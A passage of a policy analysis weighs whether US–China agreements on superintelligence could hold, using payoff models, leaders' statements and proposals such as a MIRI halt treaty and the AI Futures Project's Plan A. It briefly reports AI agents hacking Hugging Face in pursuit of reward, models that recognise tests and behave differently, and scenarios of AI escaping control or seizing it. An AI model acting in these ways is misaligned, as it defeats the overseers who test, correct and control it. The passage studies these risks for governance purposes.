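With an even chance of detection and no risk of losing control, cheating is worth 65, so the deal fails. If the government thinks cheating carries a probability *p* of losing control, and values that outcome at 0, cheating is worth 65 × (1 − *p*) and the deal holds if *p* is above about 23 per cent. If it values loss of control at −100, cheating is worth 65 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p* and the deal holds if *p* is above about 9 per cent.

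The table gives the risk of losing control above which the deal holds.

| Chance that the rival notices in time | Loss of control rated 0 | Rated −100 | Rated −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 21% | 4% |
| 25% | 35% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 23% | 9% | 1% |
| 70% | 9% | 3% | 0.5% |

A rating of 0 fits the kind of state Katzke and Futerman describe, which cares only about its own survival and so considers human extinction and total subjection to an adversary equally bad. The lower ratings fit leaders who would rather see their country dominated than everyone die.

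Fear of losing control of AI can partly replace inspection. A government that saw a 10 per cent risk of losing control and rated that outcome at −100 would keep the deal at any detection rate above about 47 per cent, rather than 80 per cent.

These figures assume that the deal carries no risk of losing control. That is reasonable for a ban on superhuman AI that both sides obey, but less so for a shared-holder arrangement, in which both countries keep frontier AI. If such a deal carried a 5 per cent risk, the threshold with an even chance of detection would rise from 9 to about 14 per cent for a government that rated loss of control at −100.

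Someone who holds the winner-take-all belief has particular reason to think *p* is high. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that the belief's assumptions make it both more likely and more dangerous. An AI able to overwhelm the world's armies would be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped, and the very fast progress that produced it would leave little time to learn how to control it.

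Many people expect AI to become immensely powerful but do not expect its makers to lose control of it. Behrens, Alfour and Miotti, who work for organisations that warn against superintelligence, sort expert opinion into several doctrines, two of which differ on this point. Both expect immensely powerful AI, but the "dominance doctrine" predicts that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower its opponents easily, while the "extinction doctrine" predicts that humanity will probably lose control.

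### Better dead than red

Fear of losing control deters a government much less once it thinks its rival is already racing. In the example, holding back while the rival races is worth 10 and joining the race is worth 40, before counting the chance of catastrophe. If the rival's project endangers everyone anyway, and joining does not add to the danger, the government should join however large the risk is.

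Joining the race is a mistake only if a second racer makes losing control of AI much more likely. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10 per cent if the rival races alone. A government that rates loss of control at −100 should still join unless doing so would raise that chance above about 29 per cent. If it rates loss of control as no worse than subordination to the rival, the threshold rises to about 78 per cent.

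Hendrycks and colleagues link attitudes like this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that similar reasoning "could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". They compare several powers taking that risk at once to global Russian roulette.

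An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing are now in a "suicide region", where both understand that AI is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The essay argues that because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, the rational choice is to ignore the risk.

That argument would suit pollution better than AI. A factory that poisons a river bears only a small part of the harm, but a country that causes human extinction dies with everyone else, so its own loss is no smaller for being shared. The essay contrasts the AI race with an ordinary market, where nobody would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. At those odds, cheating on a rival that keeps the deal would be worth only 45 in the worked example, compared with 50 for keeping it, even if cheating could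 not be detected and loss of control were no worse than subordination. The essay's conclusion holds for a country that is sure its rival is racing, but a country that trusts its rival to comply would have good reason to hold back.

Leaders and their advisers have sometimes considered defeat better than risking human extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who, when asked to weigh the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The Manhattan Project went ahead because its physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not burn. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, so each leader can choose an estimate of the risk that suits the policy they already prefer.

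A deal may be less stable if only one side fears losing control of AI than if neither does. The threat that a rival will race in response helps deter cheating. A government that assigned loss of control a payoff of −1,000 would not carry out that threat if joining the race would raise the risk from 10 to 13 per cent. A cheat without this fear could then expect a payoff of 90 whether or not its rival noticed, so even perfect inspection would not stop it.

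### Racing for safety's sake

A government may also race because it is afraid of AI. If it thinks its rival would be careless, it may prefer to build superintelligence first and do it properly. Aschenbrenner reasons similarly when he proposes spending part of an American lead on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend).

Suppose Washington thinks an American project would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and a Chinese project a 40 per cent chance. If China will build superintelligence unless the United States does so first, holding back leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Racing with a 90 per cent chance of coming first reduces it to 13 per cent. In this case, greater fear of losing control gives Washington a stronger reason to race.

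The calculation fails if haste makes the American project as dangerous as the Chinese one. It also leaves out the possibility of a deal, which would remove both risks. And Beijing can make the same calculation in reverse. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. A Chinese official could argue from that statement alone that American companies cannot be trusted with superintelligence.

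Rendall and colleagues doubt several other steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. They find it unclear how Washington would use its lead to set up an international safety regime, as he wants. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States developed superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or be defeated without losses too great for Washington to bear. An American monopoly might also empower a dictator at home. Washington would have to care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

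The events of September 2026 support this last doubt. Trump said that the American lead over China was about a year, which he considered a lot. According to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026), the heads of the leading American companies wanted a slowdown, and Amodei's version included outside audits and coordinated international guardrails. Trump refused. This was close to the situation Aschenbrenner had hoped for, in which the US had a lead and the companies were willing to give up some of it, but the president preferred to keep it. A government nearer to superintelligence might choose differently, but by then the lead might be smaller. DeepSeek's researchers already estimate the current American lead at only three to six months.

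A government worried about a careless rival could also share its safety methods with that rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare such sharing to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would reduce the danger from a Chinese project without requiring trust, though Washington would be reluctant to share safety research that also makes AI more capable.

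### Whether Beijing is afraid

Xi has called for human control of AI more often and more clearly than Trump. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete in AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted the two countries to use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other.

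He had used the same phrase in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also asked how humans could get along with thinking machines, according to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). Xinhua reports that he combined the call for human control with an appeal not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. Talk of human control therefore also helps Beijing argue that Washington should stop restricting chips. The fear may be sincere, but China's leaders would have reason to use the phrase even without it.

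"Human control" can also mean a general's required approval of a missile launch, a censor's power over what a chatbot may write, or a researcher's ability to shut down a superintelligence. *Qiushi*'s November warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival is better evidence of fear of losing control because it describes that danger directly, though the journal did not call for slower development.

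China's written rules show a similar gap. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. But the framework is only guidance. The 2023 rules on generative AI do bind companies, but they cover services offered to the Chinese public and exempt unreleased systems, where an intelligence explosion would probably begin.

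Chinese scientists, together with Western ones, have gone further than the Chinese government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, have brought together leading researchers including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for work to keep advanced AI aligned and under human control.

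The statements do not bind either government, and the participants were already more worried than most officials. But the statements show that a scientist advising Beijing and one advising Washington can describe the danger in the same words. The line drawn in Beijing is also becoming more relevant. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. People still supervise that work, but developers who want to move faster have a reason to supervise less.

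China has not visibly given up any capability out of fear of losing control of AI. Its best-documented sacrifices, such as making companies seek permission to buy Nvidia's chips, have other explanations.

### Whether Washington is afraid

When reporters asked Trump on 10 September 2026 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any," according to Constantin. He was instead concerned that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win. In the worked example, this position corresponds to a government that sets *p* at zero and dreads subordination. Such a government would stay in a deal only if the detection rate were above 80 per cent.

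He repeated the point over the following two weeks. He said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). On the day he met Xi, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

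Actions are better evidence than posts, and they support the same conclusion. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, an office Trump created to cut federal spending, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant dismissing most of those working on AI, including on AI safety. The government has since rebuilt some capacity, and CAISI now tests Chinese and American models.

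American officials take AI incidents seriously, but mostly as security threats. They banned two Anthropic models in June and proposed an alert system in September, but a government can want both measures without thinking that AI might escape its makers' control. Bessent has come closer to the fear of losing control by stressing that human judgment must stay in command.

Trump's acceptance of "minimum guardrails" in November may mean that he has become more worried about losing control of AI. It may also mean that he wanted a good meeting with Xi, since he rejected strong regulation on the same day.

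### What the incidents of 2026 add

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI and METR both published investigations on 26 August. Rendall and colleagues cite these investigations and an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems pursuing a reward knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

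A reward is the score a system receives during training for how well it has done. Developers use it as a stand-in for what they want, but a capable system may find a way to raise the score that they never intended. An AI could therefore cause harm without any hostility to people. The Hugging Face case was far from strict loss of control, since OpenAI could still examine and report on what its agents had done, but it was the kind of behaviour that would be most dangerous in a much more capable system.

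Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that Coxon's warning drew so much attention partly because it followed several incidents of AI systems hacking other companies. The incidents had more effect on public debate than on President Trump, who dismissed the danger in September, two weeks after the reports on Hugging Face became public.

Developers might also fail to notice a dangerous system. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A model that behaved well in a laboratory's tests might therefore behave differently after release. Experts disagree about whether anyone would detect misaligned AI before it took control.

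This makes it harder to argue that a laboratory would notice trouble in time. A government that relies on its companies to notice should raise its estimate of *p*, even if it thinks the models are no more likely to misbehave.

### How the estimates compare with the threshold

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Constantin reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable". If violations have an even chance of being detected, a 10 per cent risk is just enough to keep a deal stable for a government that rates loss of control at −100, but a government that rates it at 0 would need a risk of 23 per cent.

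In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, the median AI researcher gave a lower figure, a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That would be too low in either of those cases, but it would be enough to sustain a deal without inspectors if a leader rated loss of control at −1,000.

None of these figures is quite *p*. Hubinger and Hinton estimated the chance of extinction within ten years, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by then. If only superintelligence could cause the extinction, someone who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction and an even chance of superintelligence in that time would be implying a 20 per cent risk if it were built. AI could also escape control without killing everyone, which would make *p* higher. But some of the estimated danger comes from people misusing AI they still control, which would make *p* lower.

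The experts' median matters less than what the two leaders think, and their views seem far apart. Trump has put the risk of extinction at zero, and Xi has never given a number. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings discussion in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and partly because negotiators lack data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports his view alongside a more hopeful one from Matt Sheehan. Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on evaluating the risk of losing control and on testing systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test, which would not require either country to accept a binding limit first.

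Such exchanges would do more for a future deal than another general statement about human control if they led both governments to a similar estimate above the threshold, but they might instead lead both to a low estimate. Garekar judged in September that global cooperation on AI safety was unlikely before a major incident. An incident large enough to frighten both leaders might come too late to restrain the system that caused it.

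## Agreement designs that could survive the belief

A threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if a rival would risk war to carry it out, and fear of losing control of AI restrains only the leaders who feel it. A shared-holder arrangement between the United States and China needs a more dependable basis. Either the two governments have to stop believing that the winner takes all, or the terms have to ensure that neither would gain by acting on that belief.

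Changing the winner-take-all belief would be easier than designing an agreement to survive it. Joint testing, organised through the existing dialogue, might show both governments that followers keep catching up. But governments can change their minds again. If a laboratory announced AI that could improve itself without people, two sceptical governments might adopt the belief within a week, when the agreement mattered most. A lasting design therefore has to work for governments that hold the belief or may come to hold it.

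The worked example shows what designers can adjust. Cheating gains a country 40 if its rival doesn't notice and costs it 10 if the rival notices in time. The deal holds if the chance of timely detection is above

gain ÷ (gain + loss)

which here is 40 ÷ 50, the familiar 80 per cent. Designers can make detection more likely, shrink the gain from unnoticed cheating, or make discovery cost the cheat more.

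### Detecting a breakout in time

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that relies mainly on detection. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. People could keep using today's AI.

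The draft bans training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need the coalition's approval, and the coalition monitors them. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same number of operations.

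To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, data on power use, tips from whistleblowers and its members' own spying. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips at monitored sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could detect whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one.

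If an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit, so small hidden clusters pose little threat. A monitored site with 100,000 chips could reach it in under three hours. A government that threw out the inspectors could therefore break the treaty the same day, although a training run a thousand times larger than the limit would still take nearly four months. The rival government would at least know that something was wrong, and outsiders can't be sure of getting that warning today.

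Limits on training alone would not be enough, because researchers could keep finding better algorithms. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Research is much harder to check than a data centre, because a small team can test ideas with a legal number of chips, and a government that wanted the results could hide the team. A government that cheats will choose whichever route inspectors watch least well. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of illegal training runs but only half of secret research programmes, the chance of catching it is closer to a half, which is too low for a government that holds the winner-take-all belief.

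Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. The drawbacks they list are forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. Giving up the lead is the biggest obstacle. If Washington expects to win an open race four times out of five, it has no reason to accept an equal halt instead unless it fears losing control of AI, and the case for the treaty rests mainly on that fear. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist.

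An agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough. By one estimate, an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The agreement would therefore have to bring in nearly every other state, with access to AI as a reward for joining and sanctions as a threat against refusing.

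### Making a breakout less rewarding

The halt leaves the prize for winning as large as ever, whereas the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, also tries to shrink it. In this scenario, Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A because it recommends rather than predicts it. The group has some audience in Washington, since Vice President Vance read its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

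Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from late July. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, gives a shorter account in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. In 2029 the two governments stop new training runs for about six months. They take a joint census of AI chips, which the project thinks could find 98.5 per cent of them, and send inspectors to the chip factories.
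2. They put the chips in licensed data centres that each other's auditors can inspect. Engineers refit the old sites so that they can only run finished models, and build new ones for research.
3. Companies publish their research as they do it, including architectures and training methods. They keep the models' weights secret and their customers' conversations private.
4. From the early 2030s both governments raise a shared ceiling on AI ability, at the same time and by the same amount. Companies in several countries reach it.
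5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to keep stronger systems safe.
6. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, they allow superintelligence. If it has not, the pause continues.

Publishing the research does the most to reduce the gain from cheating. A secret programme's only advantage would be a head start in using methods that everyone knew. If that cut a cheat's chance of winning from 90 to 70 per cent, the gain from unnoticed cheating would fall from 40 points to 20, and a deal would need a detection rate of 67 per cent instead of 80. Openness should also speed up detection. Kokotajlo worries that a company could do a lot in the month between two visits from government auditors, or fool them. Under Plan A, research records would appear online as the work happened, and rival companies would have a strong reason to report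 violations.

The plan also deals with economic growth, the slower route to dominance. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The plan therefore caps both countries' growth at one doubling a year.

China or the United States might still hide the 1.5 per cent of chips that the census missed. The project calculates that a secret programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with so few chips. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks it could take two years should expect the other country's open laboratories to need only a few months. If those laboratories needed three months and their government took two months to decide to respond, it could discover the hidden programme as late as the 19th month and still catch up. Inspectors with an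 8 per cent chance of finding the programme each month would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding it by then. Catching up would mean abandoning the agreement's limits, but a government that expected its rival to catch up would have less reason to cheat.

The last part of the design increases what a government would lose if it were caught cheating. Each country's new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other country. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, so that the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM, except that both governments would agree beforehand to make their computing infrastructure vulnerable.

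Suppose destroying the new data centres left each country with 20, instead of the 40 it would get from an ordinary race. A country caught cheating would then lose 30. Even if it had a 90 per cent chance of winning undetected, a country would comply at any detection rate above 57 per cent. With a 70 per cent chance, that threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

The threat works only within limits, because the injured country would have to expect to lose its own new data centres in retaliation. If it noticed the cheating too late to race, it could expect 10 by doing nothing, so it would carry out the threat if that left it with 20. If the economic damage left it with only 5, it would let the cheat go ahead. A government that doubted the winner-take-all belief would be even less willing to act, because it would expect about 42 from second place. The threat is therefore believable only from a government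 that holds the belief or badly fears losing control.

### The case against Plan A

Tom Davidson criticizes this part of the plan in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software while the stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would once have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies could also immediately start using algorithms that had been published but forbidden.

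At that speed, the rival would have only days to notice the violation, decide to respond and destroy the data centres, and Davidson doubts that it would decide to. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, and by then these factories and robots might make up most of both economies. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because its compute in 2040 would fall from over half the US level to only a tenth if both countries fell back on the older chips they had kept in storage.

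As a remedy, Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but mistakes more damaging. A system with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of wrecking both economies over the decade.

Davidson's other suggestion is better. The two countries could ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through software. If the deal failed, nobody would have a stockpile of chips, and building one would take years. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with this version, but preferred his own because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent algorithms, and because plentiful chips would let companies use designs that are safer but less efficient. Davidson concedes that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does,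 but says governments could start with his version and add chips later, while few would agree to destroy valuable data centres once they had them. For two countries that fear a sudden breakout, keeping the warning time seems more valuable than having spare chips.

Some critics think neither version restricts research enough. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that scientists would probably discover and publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The project's side answered that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, and relies mainly on larger computers for progress. The reader wanted to restrict the ideas themselves, with Chinese and American researchers in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that once both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret, and the deal would last only if both were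 too frightened to try. An algorithm that needed very few chips would defeat every design that counts chips, including MIRI's, which bans the research but has no easy way to verify the ban.

Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, as expecting people working with AI on safety to reach the wrong answers and press ahead. But Soares thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt altogether. Kokotajlo similarly thinks the most likely failure is that a regulator approves a dangerous system, probably in the first years. The countries would agree on openness but not on rules for what to allow, and would argue about each case. A government could then read a rival's permissive decision as the start of a breakout.

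The date in the title is also a problem. If both governments expected the limits to end in 2040, their situation would resemble a repeated game with a known last round, and each would be increasingly tempted to move early. Allowing the pause to continue indefinitely makes the end date less certain. If several countries were at the same level, each would also gain less by going first, but a government that still held the winner-take-all belief would grow more nervous each year.

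### How such a deal could begin

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of anything like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. In Alexander's account, the deal begins after several frightening incidents convince Washington that events are out of control. The project has run about 100 war games with players acting as presidents and company heads. They fairly often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent system had escaped. Players have less to lose than presidents, so this is weak evidence about what leaders would do, but the games do show how easily a deal that depends on a crisis could come too late. Kokotajlo forecasts an even chance that AI will have fully taken over AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal in his scenario begins.

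He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, a different order from the scenario's. He mainly suggests requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computing to serve customers and no more than 20 per cent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. A regulator could check the split without much expertise. He tentatively guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

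China would gain some ground, but Kokotajlo expects its progress to slow too, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones. If he is wrong and China keeps its present pace, the United States would lose a six-month lead in a year by moving at half speed. Beijing would have more reason to take the Americans seriously, though, because Washington would be giving up something real by slowing its own companies first. A government that held the winner-take-all belief would be unlikely to pass such a law, so the law would also be some of the best available evidence that Washington did not hold it.

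Beijing might still refuse. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspection cannot save a deal if one side finds its benefits unacceptable. Chinese leaders could understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their control to stronger AI that exposed their research and loosened the Party's grip. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, and that they would want a deal only if they came to fear losing control or concluded they could not catch up.

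Kokotajlo expects the United States to be harder to persuade than China, since it is ahead. Plan A would let it keep an advantage in compute in return for giving up its lead in algorithms. Both governments would also have to know where their own chips were. Smuggling makes this harder, because if China could not account for smuggled chips, it could not prove that it had no secret project, even if it was honest. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them. The inspection equipment is a smaller obstacle. He estimates that developing it and making the first units would cost less than $10 billion.

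### Promising not to exploit a lead

A country could also try to reassure its rival about what it would do after winning. Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might do this in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They define restraint as a policy of not threatening another state's survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They want to prevent a desperate attack on the United States. They claim only that rivals may come to fear a decisive strategic advantage, not that one is possible.

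Promises a country makes before it becomes dominant may not bind it afterward, for two reasons. First, power shifts. A penalty that looks heavy now could be trivial to a country whose economy was growing explosively and which no longer needed anyone's goodwill. Second, intentions change, either because new people take office or because the prospect of so much power changes the people already there. A president could make a sincere promise in 2027 and leave both the promise and the AI to a successor who did not intend to keep it.

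Leaders usually keep public pledges partly because breaking them is embarrassing at home and damages relations abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing if the United States gained by it, and other countries can punish bad faith in later dealings only if they still have some leverage. An aggressive government could make the same pledge as a restrained one, wait until it had won, and then ignore it. In the worked example, dominance is worth 50 more than an equal deal, so the penalty for breaking the pledge would have to exceed 50 after the winner had won to deter it.

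Patell and Guest therefore also look for what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival. They think Washington could begin some of these now, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and designing hardware so that AI cannot have certain capabilities. They class escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically as more speculative. Even these guarantees depend on inspection, because a rival would still need to check that the rules were in the model and that there was no second model without them. The guarantees would also have to cover companies, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo as an extension of American state power when it mastered the board game Go.

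An agreement is more likely to survive if Beijing is unsure about the winner-take-all belief. To consider a preventive attack, Beijing would have to think it likely enough that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to gain one, and that Washington would use it to destroy China's independence. If Beijing gave each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would put the combined risk at 12.5 per cent. Suppose it would consider attacking only if that risk were above 10 per cent. Washington would then need to lower the third probability only from 50 to 40 per cent. If Beijing were certain of the first two, Washington would have to lower the third to 10 per cent.

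American promises of restraint would do less to preserve a treaty than to prevent war. Suppose they persuaded Beijing that second place was worth 30 instead of 0. If Beijing discovered an American breakout too late to race, the highest risk of war it should accept to sabotage the project would fall from about 6 per cent to 1.5 per cent. But Beijing would also have less to lose by racing. First place would still be worth 100 to it, so an even race would be worth 55 after the usual deduction of 10 for racing, while keeping an equal deal would be worth 50. Promises that bound both countries would avoid this problem by making first place worth less too.

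### Making a lead less frightening

Michael Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" pursues the same result, but each country would rely mainly on its own defences instead of the winner's good behaviour. A country that expects to survive as a great power whoever leads in AI has less to gain from leading and less reason to fear coming second.

The worked example shows how far this would have to go. If *G* is the gap in value between first and second place, with the two still averaging 50, the detection rate a deal needs is

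*G* ÷ (*G* + 25)

A gap of 100 requires 80 per cent, and cutting the gap to 75 lowers the requirement only to 75 per cent. An equal cut from 40 to 15 lowers the requirement from 62 to 38 per cent. Modest defences would therefore do little to steady a government that firmly believes the winner takes all, but a good deal for one that already expected only a partial lead.

Each country can build most of its resilience alone, without relying on the other to comply, and that resilience still protects it if a treaty collapses. But strengthening power grids, computer networks and nuclear forces is slow, and a rapid takeoff could overtake the work. Some defences also threaten the rival. Quieter submarines and better-protected hospitals do not, but interceptors that could stop a rival's missiles make their owner safer and the rival less safe, so they would narrow the gap for one government and widen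 it for the other.

Mazarr's design also conflicts with Plan A. He wants data centres that can survive an attack, while the AI Futures Project wants new ones that a rival can easily destroy. Scher and colleagues' proposed inspections and Davidson's freeze on new data centres would fit with either design. For two governments that feared each other, a chip census with a freeze, backed by defences that threaten nobody, looks sturdier than any of the published designs alone. It would still be weak against secret research.

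### Who holds the belief, and which designs last

The table assumes that both governments have signed and that neither strongly fears losing control. Strong fear on both sides would improve the prospects of the halt and Plan A in every row. Even a deal signed by two sceptics has to pass the test in the top row, because either government might change its mind while the deal is in force.

| Who holds the belief | Halt with inspections (MIRI) | Plan A | Promises of restraint | Resilient Equilibrium |
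|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments | Holds only if each would catch four violations in five in time, including secret research | May hold at first, since each would sacrifice its data centres to stop the other. Later a breakout would be too fast | Fails alone. Each expects the winner to break its promise | Fails unless the defences are strong enough to shrink the lead both expect |
| Only Washington | Shaky. Chinese inspectors must catch four American violations in five, and Beijing sees little reason to try so hard | Shaky. Beijing would not risk its own economy to avoid second place | Fails. American promises do nothing to reduce Washington's wish to win | Helps if American defences make second place bearable to Washington |
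| Only Beijing | Likely to hold while China expects to lose a race, because cheating would gain it little | Holds at first, but China's temptation grows as it catches up | Makes a Chinese attack less likely, but makes racing less risky for China | Helps if China's nuclear forces are clearly safe |
| Neither | Holds with weak inspection, but neither has much reason to sign | The limits hold. The threat to destroy data centres is empty, but hardly needed | Holds, because nobody expects a lead worth exploiting | Holds easily |
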